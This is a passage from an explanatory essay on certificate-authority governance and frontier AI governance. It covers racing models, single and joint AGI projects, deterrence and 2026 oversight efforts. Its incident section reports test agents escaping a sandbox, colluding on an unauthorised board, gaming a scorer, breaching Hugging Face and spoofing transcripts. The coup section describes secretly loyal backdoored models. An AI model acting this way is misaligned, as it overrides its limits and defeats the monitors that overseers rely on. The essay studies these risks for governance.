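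Six of the eight certificates were for websites and two were for signing software. Anyone who had noticed the flaw could have impersonated any website for 18 months. But nobody had logged a website certificate issued using any of the six before browser makers blocked them. *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026) concludes that attackers could not have used the keys against browsers that demand log receipts, including Chrome, Firefox, Edge and Safari. This is the strongest evidence that the system works, because it protected users before anybody knew about the problem.

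Many programs other than browsers do not require receipts, and nobody knows whether attackers used the keys against them. Browser makers could send out a block automatically, but Linux distributions and programming languages such as Go and Python needed software updates, which some old devices may never get. Mint's *Google, Apple and Mozilla block 8 eMudhra certificates over weak keys* (2026) reports that the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda warned that cleanup could be harder than it was after Heartbleed, a widespread software flaw found in 2014.

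EMudhra said that none of the eight had issued certificates to customers and that its root keys were unaffected. Chrome still removed the root above the affected certificates. It later decided to stop trusting new certificates from the company's remaining root because eMudhra had not satisfactorily explained how it handled keys, according to the Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* (2026). By then eMudhra had announced that it would leave the global website certificate business.

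### A few browser makers decide

Google, Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla each keep a list of trusted authorities, and each can remove an authority without the others' consent. An authority needs to be on all four lists to compete, since few shops will buy a certificate that produces an error on iPhones or in Chrome. Many companies issue certificates, but any one of these four American organisations can put an issuer out of business.

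This concentration makes enforcement fast. Mozilla's block on the eMudhra certificates reached Firefox in under three hours, without users needing to update or restart, according to Free Press Journal's *Why Did Apple, Google, Microsoft, & Mozilla Block Certificates From Indian Firm eMudhra?*. No bank supervisor or nuclear inspector can act against a foreign institution so quickly. Browser makers also have a reason to be strict, because false certificates harm their own users. The authorities are paid by websites, which may care more about price and convenience.

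The objection is that nobody elected the browser makers, and their power extends well beyond emergencies. In 2019 a proposal to limit new certificates to about 13 months failed in the CA/Browser Forum, where authorities and browser makers agree on shared rules. Shorter lifetimes improve security by limiting how long a false certificate can be used, and DigiNotar's false Google certificate was valid for two years. In February 2020 Apple announced that its software would enforce the limit despite the vote, and the authorities had to comply.

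Google's position is especially awkward because it sets rules for other certificate authorities while running one itself. From September 2027 Chrome will accept at most two active website roots from each authority, and DigiCert is moving its customers to new roots to comply. The Chrome Root Program's *Moving Forward, Together* proposes future rules, invites comments, and says feedback shaped an earlier limit on how long a root can stay on Chrome's list. An authority that disagrees with the resulting rule, however, has no independent body to appeal to.

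Government control might be worse. Kazakhstan's government told citizens to install a root certificate that would have let it read their encrypted traffic, and in 2019 Google, Apple and Mozilla blocked the certificate. The Dutch government acted in good faith in 2011, but its request delayed a block on certificates that turned out to be unsafe. Public supervision may also miss the underlying problem. SCL's *The DigiNotar Case* raised the possibility of licensing certificate authorities, but argued that a European regulation proposed in 2012 would not fix the systemic failures.

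In 2024 the European Union passed a law requiring browsers to recognise certain website certificates from authorities that its member states supervise. Hundreds of security researchers had objected that this could stop browser makers from removing an unsafe authority. The final law lets browser makers take precautionary measures over a suspected breach, but they must notify regulators and explain their reasons. Public review is a reasonable check on browser makers' power, as long as it comes after the block. Delaying the block on DigiNotar by even a week in August 2011 would have exposed many more people in Iran.

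## One AI project, several rivals, or one project under joint control

A few companies each train their own frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and decide how to use them. They hold this capability separately, just as certificate authorities each hold the power to issue web certificates. Some people want governments to merge these efforts before anyone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do nearly all the mental work that people do. Others think a merger would create the most dangerous monopoly in history. Some proposals call for a single project that several countries would control jointly.

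### The case for one project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued for a government project in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024. He expected AGI around 2027 and, soon afterwards, superintelligence, which is AI far better than people at nearly everything. He thought superintelligence could give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that private companies could not protect it from Chinese spies, so he predicted that the American government would be running an AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He also wanted a close coalition of democracies, and compared it to the wartime atomic partnership with Britain, which Congress ended in 1946.

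A merger would remove the Western companies' fear of being overtaken by one another. Today, a company that delays a model for six months of safety tests may lose customers and investors to a rival that doesn't.

A single project might also be easier to guard. A trained model consists of a large set of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies them has the model. If five companies each have their own model, a thief who wants one needs to get past only the weakest company's security.

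A lead can also give a developer time to be cautious. If the nearest rival is eight months behind, the leader can stop for six months to study a model it doesn't understand and still be ahead when it resumes. But if three Western companies are within weeks of one another, none can stop for that long without losing its place, even if all three are eight months ahead of China. Aschenbrenner wanted a comfortable American lead partly to allow for such a pause.

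Each project may also make its own mistakes, so more projects could mean more chances of building an AI that nobody can control. The risk of misuse rises with the number of separate possessors in the same way.

All of this assumes that the leader will use its lead to work on safety. The United States had a four-year lead in atomic weapons and kept building bombs throughout.

### A model of the race

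*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of teams racing to build a powerful AI. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and then chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

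The number μ measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. If μ is small, the teams have similar skill, so a slightly more reckless team can overtake a careful one, but recklessness helps a team little if μ is large.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

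Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to an equally careful rival is worth *s* × *e* to that team. But the team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case a disaster is now more likely by ε. It stops cutting corners when the gain equals the loss:

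*se*/μ = 1/*n*, so *s* = μ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1

With μ = 1 and *e* = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and five teams each choose 0.2, so the risk of disaster rises from 50% to 80%. A small cut in safety improves a team's chances by the same amount however many rivals it has. But a team with four rivals is already unlikely to win, so it loses less by making its own AI more dangerous.

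The formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derived give these risks of disaster when enmity is at its maximum of 1:

| What each team knows | μ | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 1 | 50% | 80% |
| Its own capability | 1 | 67% | 83% |
| Everyone's capability | 1 | 67% | 83% |
| Nobody's capability | 2 | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 2 | 33% | 67% |
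| Everyone's capability | 2 | 42% | 67% |
| Nobody's capability | 10 | 0% | 0% |
| Its own capability | 10 | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's capability | 10 | 9.7% | 22% |

Extra teams lower the risk in only one row, where skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

When every team's capability is public, the leading team sets its safety at Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead over the second team. Doubling the lead doubles the team's safety, until it reaches full safety. This is a mathematical version of Aschenbrenner's argument for a comfortable lead.

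Better relations between teams also reduce the risk. With μ = 1 and no information, halving the enmity among five teams lowers it from 80% to 60%. Merging the five into two instead would lower it to 50%.

In the table, the risk is lowest when teams know nothing about one another, which is a problem for anyone who wants outside verification. A team that sees a rival close behind has a reason to cut precautions. But making capabilities public can be safer than having each team know only its own. With two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and μ = 1, the risk is 42% in the first case and 56% in the second. Teams in the model also learn only about capabilities, not precautions. Inspectors who could check precautions might help teams keep an agreement to be careful, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest such agreements as a way out of the race.

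These results assume that the first team to finish wins everything, that safety precautions always slow a team down, and that no government can punish a reckless team. If customers preferred safer models, or if safety research made models more useful, teams would have less reason to neglect safety. Nobody has measured μ or *e* for real AI companies, so the percentages show only how the risk changes with the conditions.

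The model's most important omission is what the winner does next. It counts a working AI as a success even if the owner uses it to rule everyone else. In the model, a lone team has no reason to cut precautions because it has no rival to beat, so a monopoly can never turn out to be dangerous.

### What a merger would change

A merger could make the race with China either slower or faster. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, points out in a rough note, *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), that pooling the West's chips and data centres could speed up American work. The United States could then slow down later and still stay ahead. But China might merge its own companies in response. Suppose a merger extends an American lead from eight months to twelve, and China's response cuts that by five. The lead is then seven months, and both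 sides are moving faster.

The United States might not gain those four months at all. A single project could be more bureaucratic and less inventive, and China might try to slow it down, for example by blockading Taiwan, which makes most advanced chips. A government that had justified the merger as a way to beat China would also find it politically harder to pause, even with a big lead.

Forethought accepts that a merger would probably reduce racing among Western companies, but perhaps not by much. Teams inside one project can still compete, and regulation could restrain separate companies. Competition also has benefits, because rivals examine each other's systems and publish safety research to look responsible.

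Security has a similar trade-off. One project would have fewer systems to defend and more government help, but it would be a more tempting target, and attackers might start earlier. Some weaknesses grow with the number of employees and buildings, so a very large project could be harder to protect than several small ones. The note concludes that stealing the weights from a single project would probably be harder, which should keep out criminals and weaker states. Its conclusion about China is less certain, because China has the skill and would have more reason to try.

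The clearest drawback of a single project is that it would put power in fewer hands. Without competitors, the project would have less reason to sell its best systems, so everyone else would fall further behind it. Fewer outsiders would have the expertise to spot wrongdoing. The project and the president's administration would also probably grow closer, making each less of a check on the other.

A well-designed project could reduce these dangers by licensing its models to many companies and letting outsiders examine its work. Forethought replies that such rules are easier to reverse than competition is. A company with rivals shares its best models because it would otherwise lose business, while a monopoly shares them only under a policy that it sets itself and can change in its own favour.

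The note's best but very uncertain guess is that a merger would do more harm than good. That guess depends on several disputed judgements. One is that the government could secure several companies well enough, a subject on which the note claims no expertise. Another is that the chance of catastrophe from AI that pursues its own goals is below 10%. Someone who puts that chance at 50% could reasonably accept more concentrated power in exchange for even a modest reduction in racing.

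Some arrangements also fall between one project and many. A central project could do only the expensive early training and the safety tests, then share models nearly as good as its best with private companies, which would adapt and sell them. Or the companies could stay separate but need approval from a central body before training a much more capable AI. This would put the most dangerous decision under a form of joint control without giving one organisation all the models.

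### How a small group could take power

Even a dictator needs soldiers and officials who will carry out orders. The Soviet coup of August 1991 collapsed partly because troops refused to storm the Russian parliament. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this protection by replacing the people who might refuse. It describes a scenario in which a military rushes during a crisis to buy robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state. Nobody specifies which takes priority when the two conflict, so in some situations the robots follow illegal orders.

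An AI could also have a hidden loyalty. For example, a chief executive might replace the company's engineers with AI systems that obey any lawful instruction, then tell them to make the next models secretly loyal to him. Those models could pass the loyalty on to their successors. If the armed forces bought robots years later that ran on one of these models, the robots could pass every test and then help the executive seize power. In small demonstrations, researchers have trained models to show a behaviour only when a trigger appears, but nobody has shown such a loyalty surviving several generations of models and military testing.

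A third route to power is exclusive access to the best models. A few executives or officials might keep them for themselves, citing security, and use them to design weapons, plan strategy or break into other military systems. Forethought estimates that by 2030 an AI company could run millions or even billions of copies of a system as capable as a human expert. Past coups have succeeded with a few battalions, because the plotters needed only to stop other forces from intervening.

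A sole project makes each of these routes easier, because no competitor would have the skill to find a hidden loyalty or the computing power to resist. Having several projects would not remove the danger, since any of their leaders could try the same thing and a president could pressure all of them.

These scenarios require AI far beyond what existed when the report appeared, and the first two also require armies and governments to depend on it. AI workers could also make a coup harder if their makers trained them to refuse illegal orders, because the AI workers would not fear a superior officer. But somebody has to decide which orders are illegal and check that the training worked, and in a monopoly those people work for the person they are supposed to restrain.

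Forethought recommends that outside groups audit models for hidden loyalties, that developers share powerful models with several independent parties, and that armed forces buy AI from more than one supplier. No single person should be able to direct enough military AI to stage a coup. A determined leader acting alone could cancel many of these rules, but not all of them. The rules may also keep people from attempting a coup in the first place, because nobody would see an easy opportunity.

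People who worry more about losing control of AI than about human dictators also have a reason to care about coups. A reader commenting on the forum post *AI-enabled coups* points out that plotters would have to trust AI to seize power for them and could not easily use other people to supervise it. If the AI had aims of its own, the plotters would have removed the main obstacles in its way.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival

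If one country came close to superintelligence, others might try to stop it before seeing how it behaved. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that rivals would sabotage any state's bid for dominance through AI. They call the resulting stand-off mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

Under MAIM, states threaten to act against an AI project before it succeeds, whereas under nuclear deterrence they threaten to punish an attack after it happens. The MAIM threat is supposed to stop the project from starting. The possible responses range from covert interference to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, military strikes on data centres.

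The reasoning closely follows Powell's account of preventive war. It is also a problem for supporters of a national race, because if superintelligence would bring decisive military power, the race to build it gives the other side a reason to attack.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says that threats of sabotage may be the default outcome, and cites earlier operations against the German, Iranian and North Korean nuclear programmes. Those examples are not very encouraging, because North Korea built nuclear weapons anyway. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives a more hopeful account of deterrence. In a race each side speeds up to stay ahead, but a state that fears sabotage has a reason to slow its own work as well.

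The threat works only if each side can see what the other is doing and can stop it without starting a wider war.

The hardest part of deterring a rival AI project may be seeing how far it has progressed. Spies and satellites can find data centres and track chip purchases, but AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that these may be poor guides to progress. American officials of both parties said they were surprised by R1, a model the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek had relied partly on better algorithms, which satellites cannot detect. Work is also spread across many companies and sites, and a breakthrough might come faster than governments can interpret what they see.

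False alarms would be a serious danger even with good intelligence. Suppose a rival has a 1% chance of making a real bid for dominance in any given year, and an intelligence agency detects 90% of real bids but raises a false alarm in 5% of years without one. Because years without a bid are so much more common, only about 15% of the agency's alarms would be real, and a government that attacked at every alarm would usually attack a rival that wasn't bidding for dominance.

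Spying can also look like theft, since a spy who can measure a rival's progress can probably copy some of it. If each side believes the other may strike first, both have a reason to strike sooner.

Good security also undermines deterrence. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and covert sabotage, missiles would be the only remaining threat and the stand-off would become dangerously unstable. Supporters of a single project want one that no foreign state can penetrate, which conflicts with MAIM because MAIM depends on foreign states being able to disable projects.

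According to AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and colleagues propose making the stand-off safer through measures such as communication and verification between rivals, and building data centres in remote places where an attack would kill fewer people. They also want states to be able to tell a dangerous project from a data centre that only serves customers.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in reply to critics that states would probably threaten sabotage whether or not anyone recommended it. They say no superpower would accept a rival gaining a permanent advantage, so the useful question is how to make its reaction less dangerous. This is persuasive as a forecast but less so as a reason to rely on sabotage, since states may be inclined to attack without having the restraint or the knowledge of rival projects that deterrence needs. An attack can also leave states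 knowing less about a rival's program, as the 2025 strikes on Iran did.

Two essays from RAND, an American research institute, suggest other routes to stability. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* calls for mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience in place of threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) concentrates on resilience. It recommends that the United States make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop defences against a rival's AI-enabled forces. A country that expects to survive its rival's success has less reason to attack first. But this works only if defences can keep up with the rival's AI, and people who think superintelligence would give a decisive advantage doubt that they can.

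### One project, several governments

Joint control is meant to keep the benefits of a single project without giving them all to one country. Proposals differ mainly in who joins and how much AI work would remain legal outside the project.

In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, which would be the only body allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would enforce a ban on anyone else developing it. The consortium resembles Lilienthal's Atomic Development Authority and would raise the same question of who would let it carry out inspections and enforce its rules.

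A "CERN for AI" usually means something less restrictive. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, is funded by member states according to national income, and each has one vote on its council. Its founding convention requires it to publish its results and avoid military work. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, cited CERN in February 2025 as a model for shared European AI computing centres. Such a centre would help researchers who can't afford their own, but it would not stop a company from building something more dangerous elsewhere. CERN's publication rule would also be a poor one for model weights that could help an attacker.

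Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recommends a commercial precedent, Intelsat, an international organisation that owned and ran a worldwide network of communications satellites. The United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia formed it in 1964. COMSAT, a private company that the US government had set up, managed the system, and contractors built the satellites.

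The voting rules gave the United States control but not complete freedom:

- It began with 60.1% of the votes, based on its use of international telephone lines, and its share could never fall below 50.5%.
- Fourteen kinds of important decision needed 12.5% of the votes in addition to the American ones. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5% between them, so at least one European government had to agree.
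- For some of those decisions, including budgets and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. Europe could therefore delay a decision but not block it forever.

In practice the members made most decisions unanimously. Intelsat's network covered every continent by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. The United States had also agreed to renegotiate the terms. The permanent rules of 1973 capped its share at 40% and began to move management away from COMSAT. Intelsat kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for more than a decade, then lost business to regional satellites and fibre-optic cables. Its members privatised it in 2001.

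Intelsat shows that a technological leader will sometimes accept partners without being forced to. The United States could have built the network alone, but it wanted to win over developing countries during the Cold War, and it needed foreign consent for ground stations. However, no member could use a communications satellite to dominate the others. The American promise to renegotiate was easier to believe because the United States would still need those ground stations in 1973, whereas a country with superintelligence might need its partners much less.

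Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts the Intelsat model to AI in unusual detail. The project would have nine founders. Five of them, the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, already share intelligence, and the other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, matter to the chip supply. Members would stop training frontier models outside the project, which would hire one or more AI companies to do the work. China would not be a founder, on the assumption that the United States would refuse to include it, but could join later.

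| Who holds the shares | Share |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founders together | 15% |
| Countries that agree not to train frontier models | 10% |
| Later members, including companies | 23% |

Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Releasing weights, deploying a model or changing its basic goals would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. The United States alone, or any four other founders together, could veto such a decision.

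The test based on founders matters more than the one based on votes. Companies' shares would carry no voting rights, so if companies bought the whole 23%, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 points, or about 67.5%. Unless the treaty counted those shares differently, the United States would then pass the two-thirds test alone, but it would still need five other founders.

The proposal also includes physical measures to enforce the rules. Half the data centres would be in the United States and the rest in other founding countries. The project would encrypt the model weights, if that proves technically feasible, and give each founder a part. Nobody could decrypt them without six of the nine founders. The internet's root key has a similar threshold rule, under which five of seven shares can recover it.

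Splitting the weights protects them best when the model is not running. To run a model, a data centre normally has to decrypt its weights, and whoever controls the building may then be able to copy them. The proposal therefore adds kill switches that would let the founders shut down the data centres if the United States tried to take them over. The proposal is unclear about whether one founder could use the switches alone. If one could, and each of the nine founders had an independent 10% chance of doing so needlessly in a crisis, the chance of a needless shutdown would be 61%. Requiring several founders to agree would reduce false shutdowns, but it would also give the United States more time to disable the switches on its own soil. Urenco's partners face the same difficulty with plants that a host government could seize.

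The United States might accept this in return for money, foreign talent and a secure supply of chips. The other founders could threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment, and the proposal also lists cyberattacks and war among the threats some countries could make. According to the proposal, weak threats might be enough because the other founders would be asking for little, leaving the United States in control of nearly everything. Letting the United States keep that control makes the plan more feasible but limits how much it would restrain Washington.

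Forethought tentatively calls an international project the most desirable feasible option but expects many of the details to be wrong. Such a project would constrain one country's leaders more than an American government project would, but it would be slower and, with more people involved, easier to infiltrate. It would reduce racing compared with regulated private companies, but it would also concentrate power.

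A reader commenting on a forum copy of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* objects that it could be hard or even impossible to keep the technology from spreading in a project with many countries. A. Q. Khan's theft from Urenco makes this a reasonable worry, although private companies may leak too. A project that left China out would probably also have to race China, deter it or persuade it to stop.

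### How big the leads are

A merger is less urgent if nobody is about to gain a monopoly. After OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, its competitors took about a year to match it. Since then, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have each ranked first in major comparisons.

Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. Estimates for open models, whose weights anyone can download, depend heavily on the method and the date. Epoch put their lag behind the best closed models at about a year in late 2024 and about three months in October 2025.

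These figures suggest that leads have been short. But they cover only released models, and a company may have a much better one that it uses internally. Test scores also don't measure advantages in data centres.

Rising costs tend to reduce the number of AI projects, but not necessarily to one. Forethought points out that if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two projects can split the revenue and both make money. If training cost $100 billion and the market were worth $250 billion, a second company would have a reason to enter.

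AI that does AI research could make a short lead far more important. Suppose a leader automates its research seven months before its nearest rival and then works five times faster. When the rival automates its own research seven months later, the leader will have made progress that would have taken 35 months at the old pace. If chip shortages or slow experiments limit the speed-up to 1.5 times, that figure falls to about ten months.

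Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers both the possibility that bottlenecks may slow progress enough for competitors to catch up soon, and the possibility that progress may accelerate enough to turn the first project into a de facto world government. The short leads that Epoch measured are weak evidence against the second outcome, because people did most of the research in those years.

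One way to limit a leader's advantage is to make it sell slightly weaker models to its competitors. Forethought suggests selling the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective compute (which counts gains from better algorithms) used for the leader's best model. Buyers would be about a year behind if the leader's effective compute grew tenfold every year, but only a month behind if automated research made it grow tenfold every month. The lead would therefore shrink just when a lead became most dangerous. But each sale would also create another place from which thieves could steal powerful weights.

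## Attempts in 2026 to share oversight of frontier AI

The jointly controlled AI projects that some researchers want were still proposals in 2026. Governments and companies tried looser arrangements that year, promising outside verification, common standards or warnings to one another, while each company kept its own models. A breach in July had already tested how quickly anyone, including the developer, can find out what an AI system has done.

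### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well AI agents could exploit flaws in software. Agents are programs that carry out long tasks without step-by-step instructions. In the test, called ExploitGym, each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. Instead, hundreds of them worked together to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

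Within four hours, the agents found a way to cheat on the whole test, according to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), one of three outside investigators. They then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept the cheats. About 1,200 agents used a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports more than 70,000 messages and 700 agents that took part in the attack.

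Hugging Face made the intrusion public before OpenAI had linked it to its own test. The Record reports that Hugging Face found unauthorised access to some internal datasets and credentials, but no tampering with the public models that other developers download. Hugging Face's security team tried to use frontier AI models to study more than 17,000 recorded events, and complained that the models' safety filters blocked some of the work.

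| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May | The behaviour behind the breach first appears in OpenAI's research environment |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 20 July | OpenAI concludes that its agents were probably responsible |
| 27 July | Hugging Face publishes a detailed reconstruction |
| 30 July | Hugging Face corrects what it had said about third parties |
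| 26 August | OpenAI and the outside investigators publish their reports |

Identifying the attacker therefore took a week from the end of the attack, and four days from Hugging Face's announcement. That is fast for an ordinary hacking case, where investigators may never identify the attacker. But OpenAI was looking for its own software on its own computers, and it had earlier chances to notice. CyberScoop reports that the company traced the behaviour back more than two months and called the breach a failure of alignment (making an AI pursue the aims its developers intend) as much as of security. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others.

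Hugging Face's account also changed as it learned more. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* defends both the cautious first notice and the later corrections, arguing that the evidence had changed. Any system for reporting AI incidents will have to allow for such corrections. If governments punish early reports that turn out to be incomplete, companies will wait to report until they are certain.

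### What the outside review added

OpenAI let two people from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, work on its premises for a total of six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the work, which OpenAI did not pay for.

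In late July, Fortune (2026) described agents searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass the test, and quoted a Hugging Face employee who thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things". A month later, the review's investigators concluded instead that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the scoring program worked. To prevent a repeat, a company that believes the first explanation may only lock the answers away, which would not remove the agents' reason for investigating the scoring program.

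The investigators also found that 7% of the transcripts they examined were spoofed, which is a problem for any plan to oversee AI by reading records of its actions. If false transcripts are scattered at random, an inspector who reads 20 has a 77% chance of seeing at least one, and may not recognise it. Nuclear inspectors also face operators who falsify accounts, but AI oversight has the added difficulty that the system being inspected can write its own records.

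OpenAI could remove information from the published report. Wijk and colleagues state that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI withheld nothing important to their conclusions. That assurance is useful because they have reputations to lose, but they were there by invitation, whereas official investigators of an airliner crash don't need the airline's permission.

METR says a full investigation would go much further. According to The Decoder, it would have to establish, among other things, whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and whether the developer's repairs dealt with the cause. This could take weeks or months, but narrower first reports could give the public the basic facts sooner. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack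 "a major warning shot" that might be the last.

Hugging Face found its intruder without help, but news of a second incident took much longer to reach the people affected. OpenAI's agents reportedly gained access in June 2026 to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI knew of it in August and told the Australian government in September. Better monitoring could have helped OpenAI find out sooner, but only a duty to report could have shortened the delay in telling the government.

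### A call from twenty countries

On 21 September 2026 a group of presidents, prime ministers and foreign ministers published a joint appeal that cited recent cases of AI systems getting around test safeguards and into real-world systems. President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) makes three requests:

1. Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before they deploy a model and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks.
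2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that every region has access to trusted evaluation.
3. Members of the United Nations should build on existing bodies and consider a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses agreed levels of capability.

If companies and governments did all this, outside evaluators would see a lot. But the appeal names nobody who could stop a company from training or releasing a model, and no penalty for keeping evaluators out. It addresses the request for "mandatory" testing to the companies, which can promise to test but can't require one another to. Only governments can do that, and the second request doesn't include compulsory testing.

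Testing before release would also have missed part of the danger in July. In its technical report, OpenAI attributes the intrusion mainly to a highly capable research model that it used only internally. A company can run such a model for months without deploying it, and the July breach happened during a test. A rule tied to the release date would also need to cover how companies contain models they are still studying.

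The third request is the most ambitious and the vaguest. The institution would "convene states" when a model passed a threshold, but the appeal doesn't specify the threshold or what the states would do. The IAEA, by contrast, has a set procedure for escalating cases from its Board to the Security Council.

Twenty-two people signed on behalf of the European Commission and 20 countries: Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counts 21 countries, possibly because Finland's president and prime minister both signed.

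The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign. The first two are home to nearly all the companies the appeal is about, so most of the signatories have no frontier developer to regulate. The signatories do have some leverage, because the Netherlands and Germany supply equipment that chipmakers need, and the European Union's AI Act lets the Commission demand information about the most capable models and restrict their sale in Europe. But a company that loses the European market can still train a dangerous model in California.

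### An IAEA for AI, from 2023

In May 2023, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would probably need something like the IAEA for superintelligence. The agency they proposed would cover any project above a certain level of capability or computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards and restrict how they deployed their models. They suggested that, until governments created the agency, companies could voluntarily adopt some of the measures it might later require.

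António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said the next month that he favoured the idea, but that only member states could create such an agency. In 2024 an advisory body he had appointed did not recommend creating one yet, though it thought an agency with powers to verify and enforce might become necessary if the risks grew. In August 2025 member states in the General Assembly set up only a panel of 40 scientists to summarise research and an annual meeting for governments to discuss AI, neither of which can inspect companies.

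China separately proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation in 2025, possibly based in Shanghai. Xi Jinping promoted it that autumn at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders, where he said it could set governance rules and make AI a "public good for the international community", according to Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*. Trump had already left for Washington, and his government rejected attempts to regulate AI through international bodies.

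The September 2026 appeal therefore returned to a three-year-old idea, with less detail than the original proposal. OpenAI's leaders had proposed an agency that could restrict deployment, while the 20 countries asked for one that could call a meeting. The caution is understandable, since governments that can't agree on an agency's powers may still agree to discuss it. But it left the hard questions for later, including whether inspectors could verify limits on AI at all.

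### The channel between Washington and Beijing

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to begin new talks on AI safety. American and Chinese officials had previously held one formal meeting on AI, in Geneva in 2024. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) cites former American officials who think such talks offer insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Because the talks could expose this information, Beijing has as much reason to say little as Washington has to attend.

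The first session of the US-China dialogue on AI took place in New York in September 2026. It was part of a round of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The Chinese news site Wallstreetcn reported that Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, led the session. Including AI in the trade talks brought it senior officials and regular meetings, but also tied it to a trade truce that expires on 10 January 2027.

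Later that month Trump and Xi met in Washington and agreed on a dialogue and a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), the White House called both "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI, and said the two sides had agreed on the name. Chinese officials continued to refer to an AI dialogue. Both governments said the dialogue would cover risks and benefits and that its next meeting would be in November.

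Neither government has explained which incidents would justify an alert. Berkowitz found it unclear what each side would have to tell the other. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that by mid-November, public statements still did not say who would staff the channel or what would follow a warning. Each side would see only what the other decided to report, would have no power to stop the other's activities, and would face no penalty for staying silent.

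A threshold would solve only part of the problem, because a government cannot report what its companies haven't told it. If the July agents had broken into a Chinese company, Beijing could have known about an attack from American computers for days before anyone in Washington could explain it. Suppose a company notices 80% of serious incidents promptly and tells its government promptly about 80% of those, and the government promptly alerts its counterpart to 80% of the incidents it hears about in time. Only about half of serious incidents (0.8³, or 51%) would lead to a prompt warning.

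Still, a channel that works half the time could prevent a serious mistake. A state under attack from AI agents may assume that a rival government sent them, and a quick admission that a test has gone wrong gives the state a reason not to retaliate. But a government that had ordered an attack could also call it an accident, so the admission would be more believable if outsiders could check the company's records.

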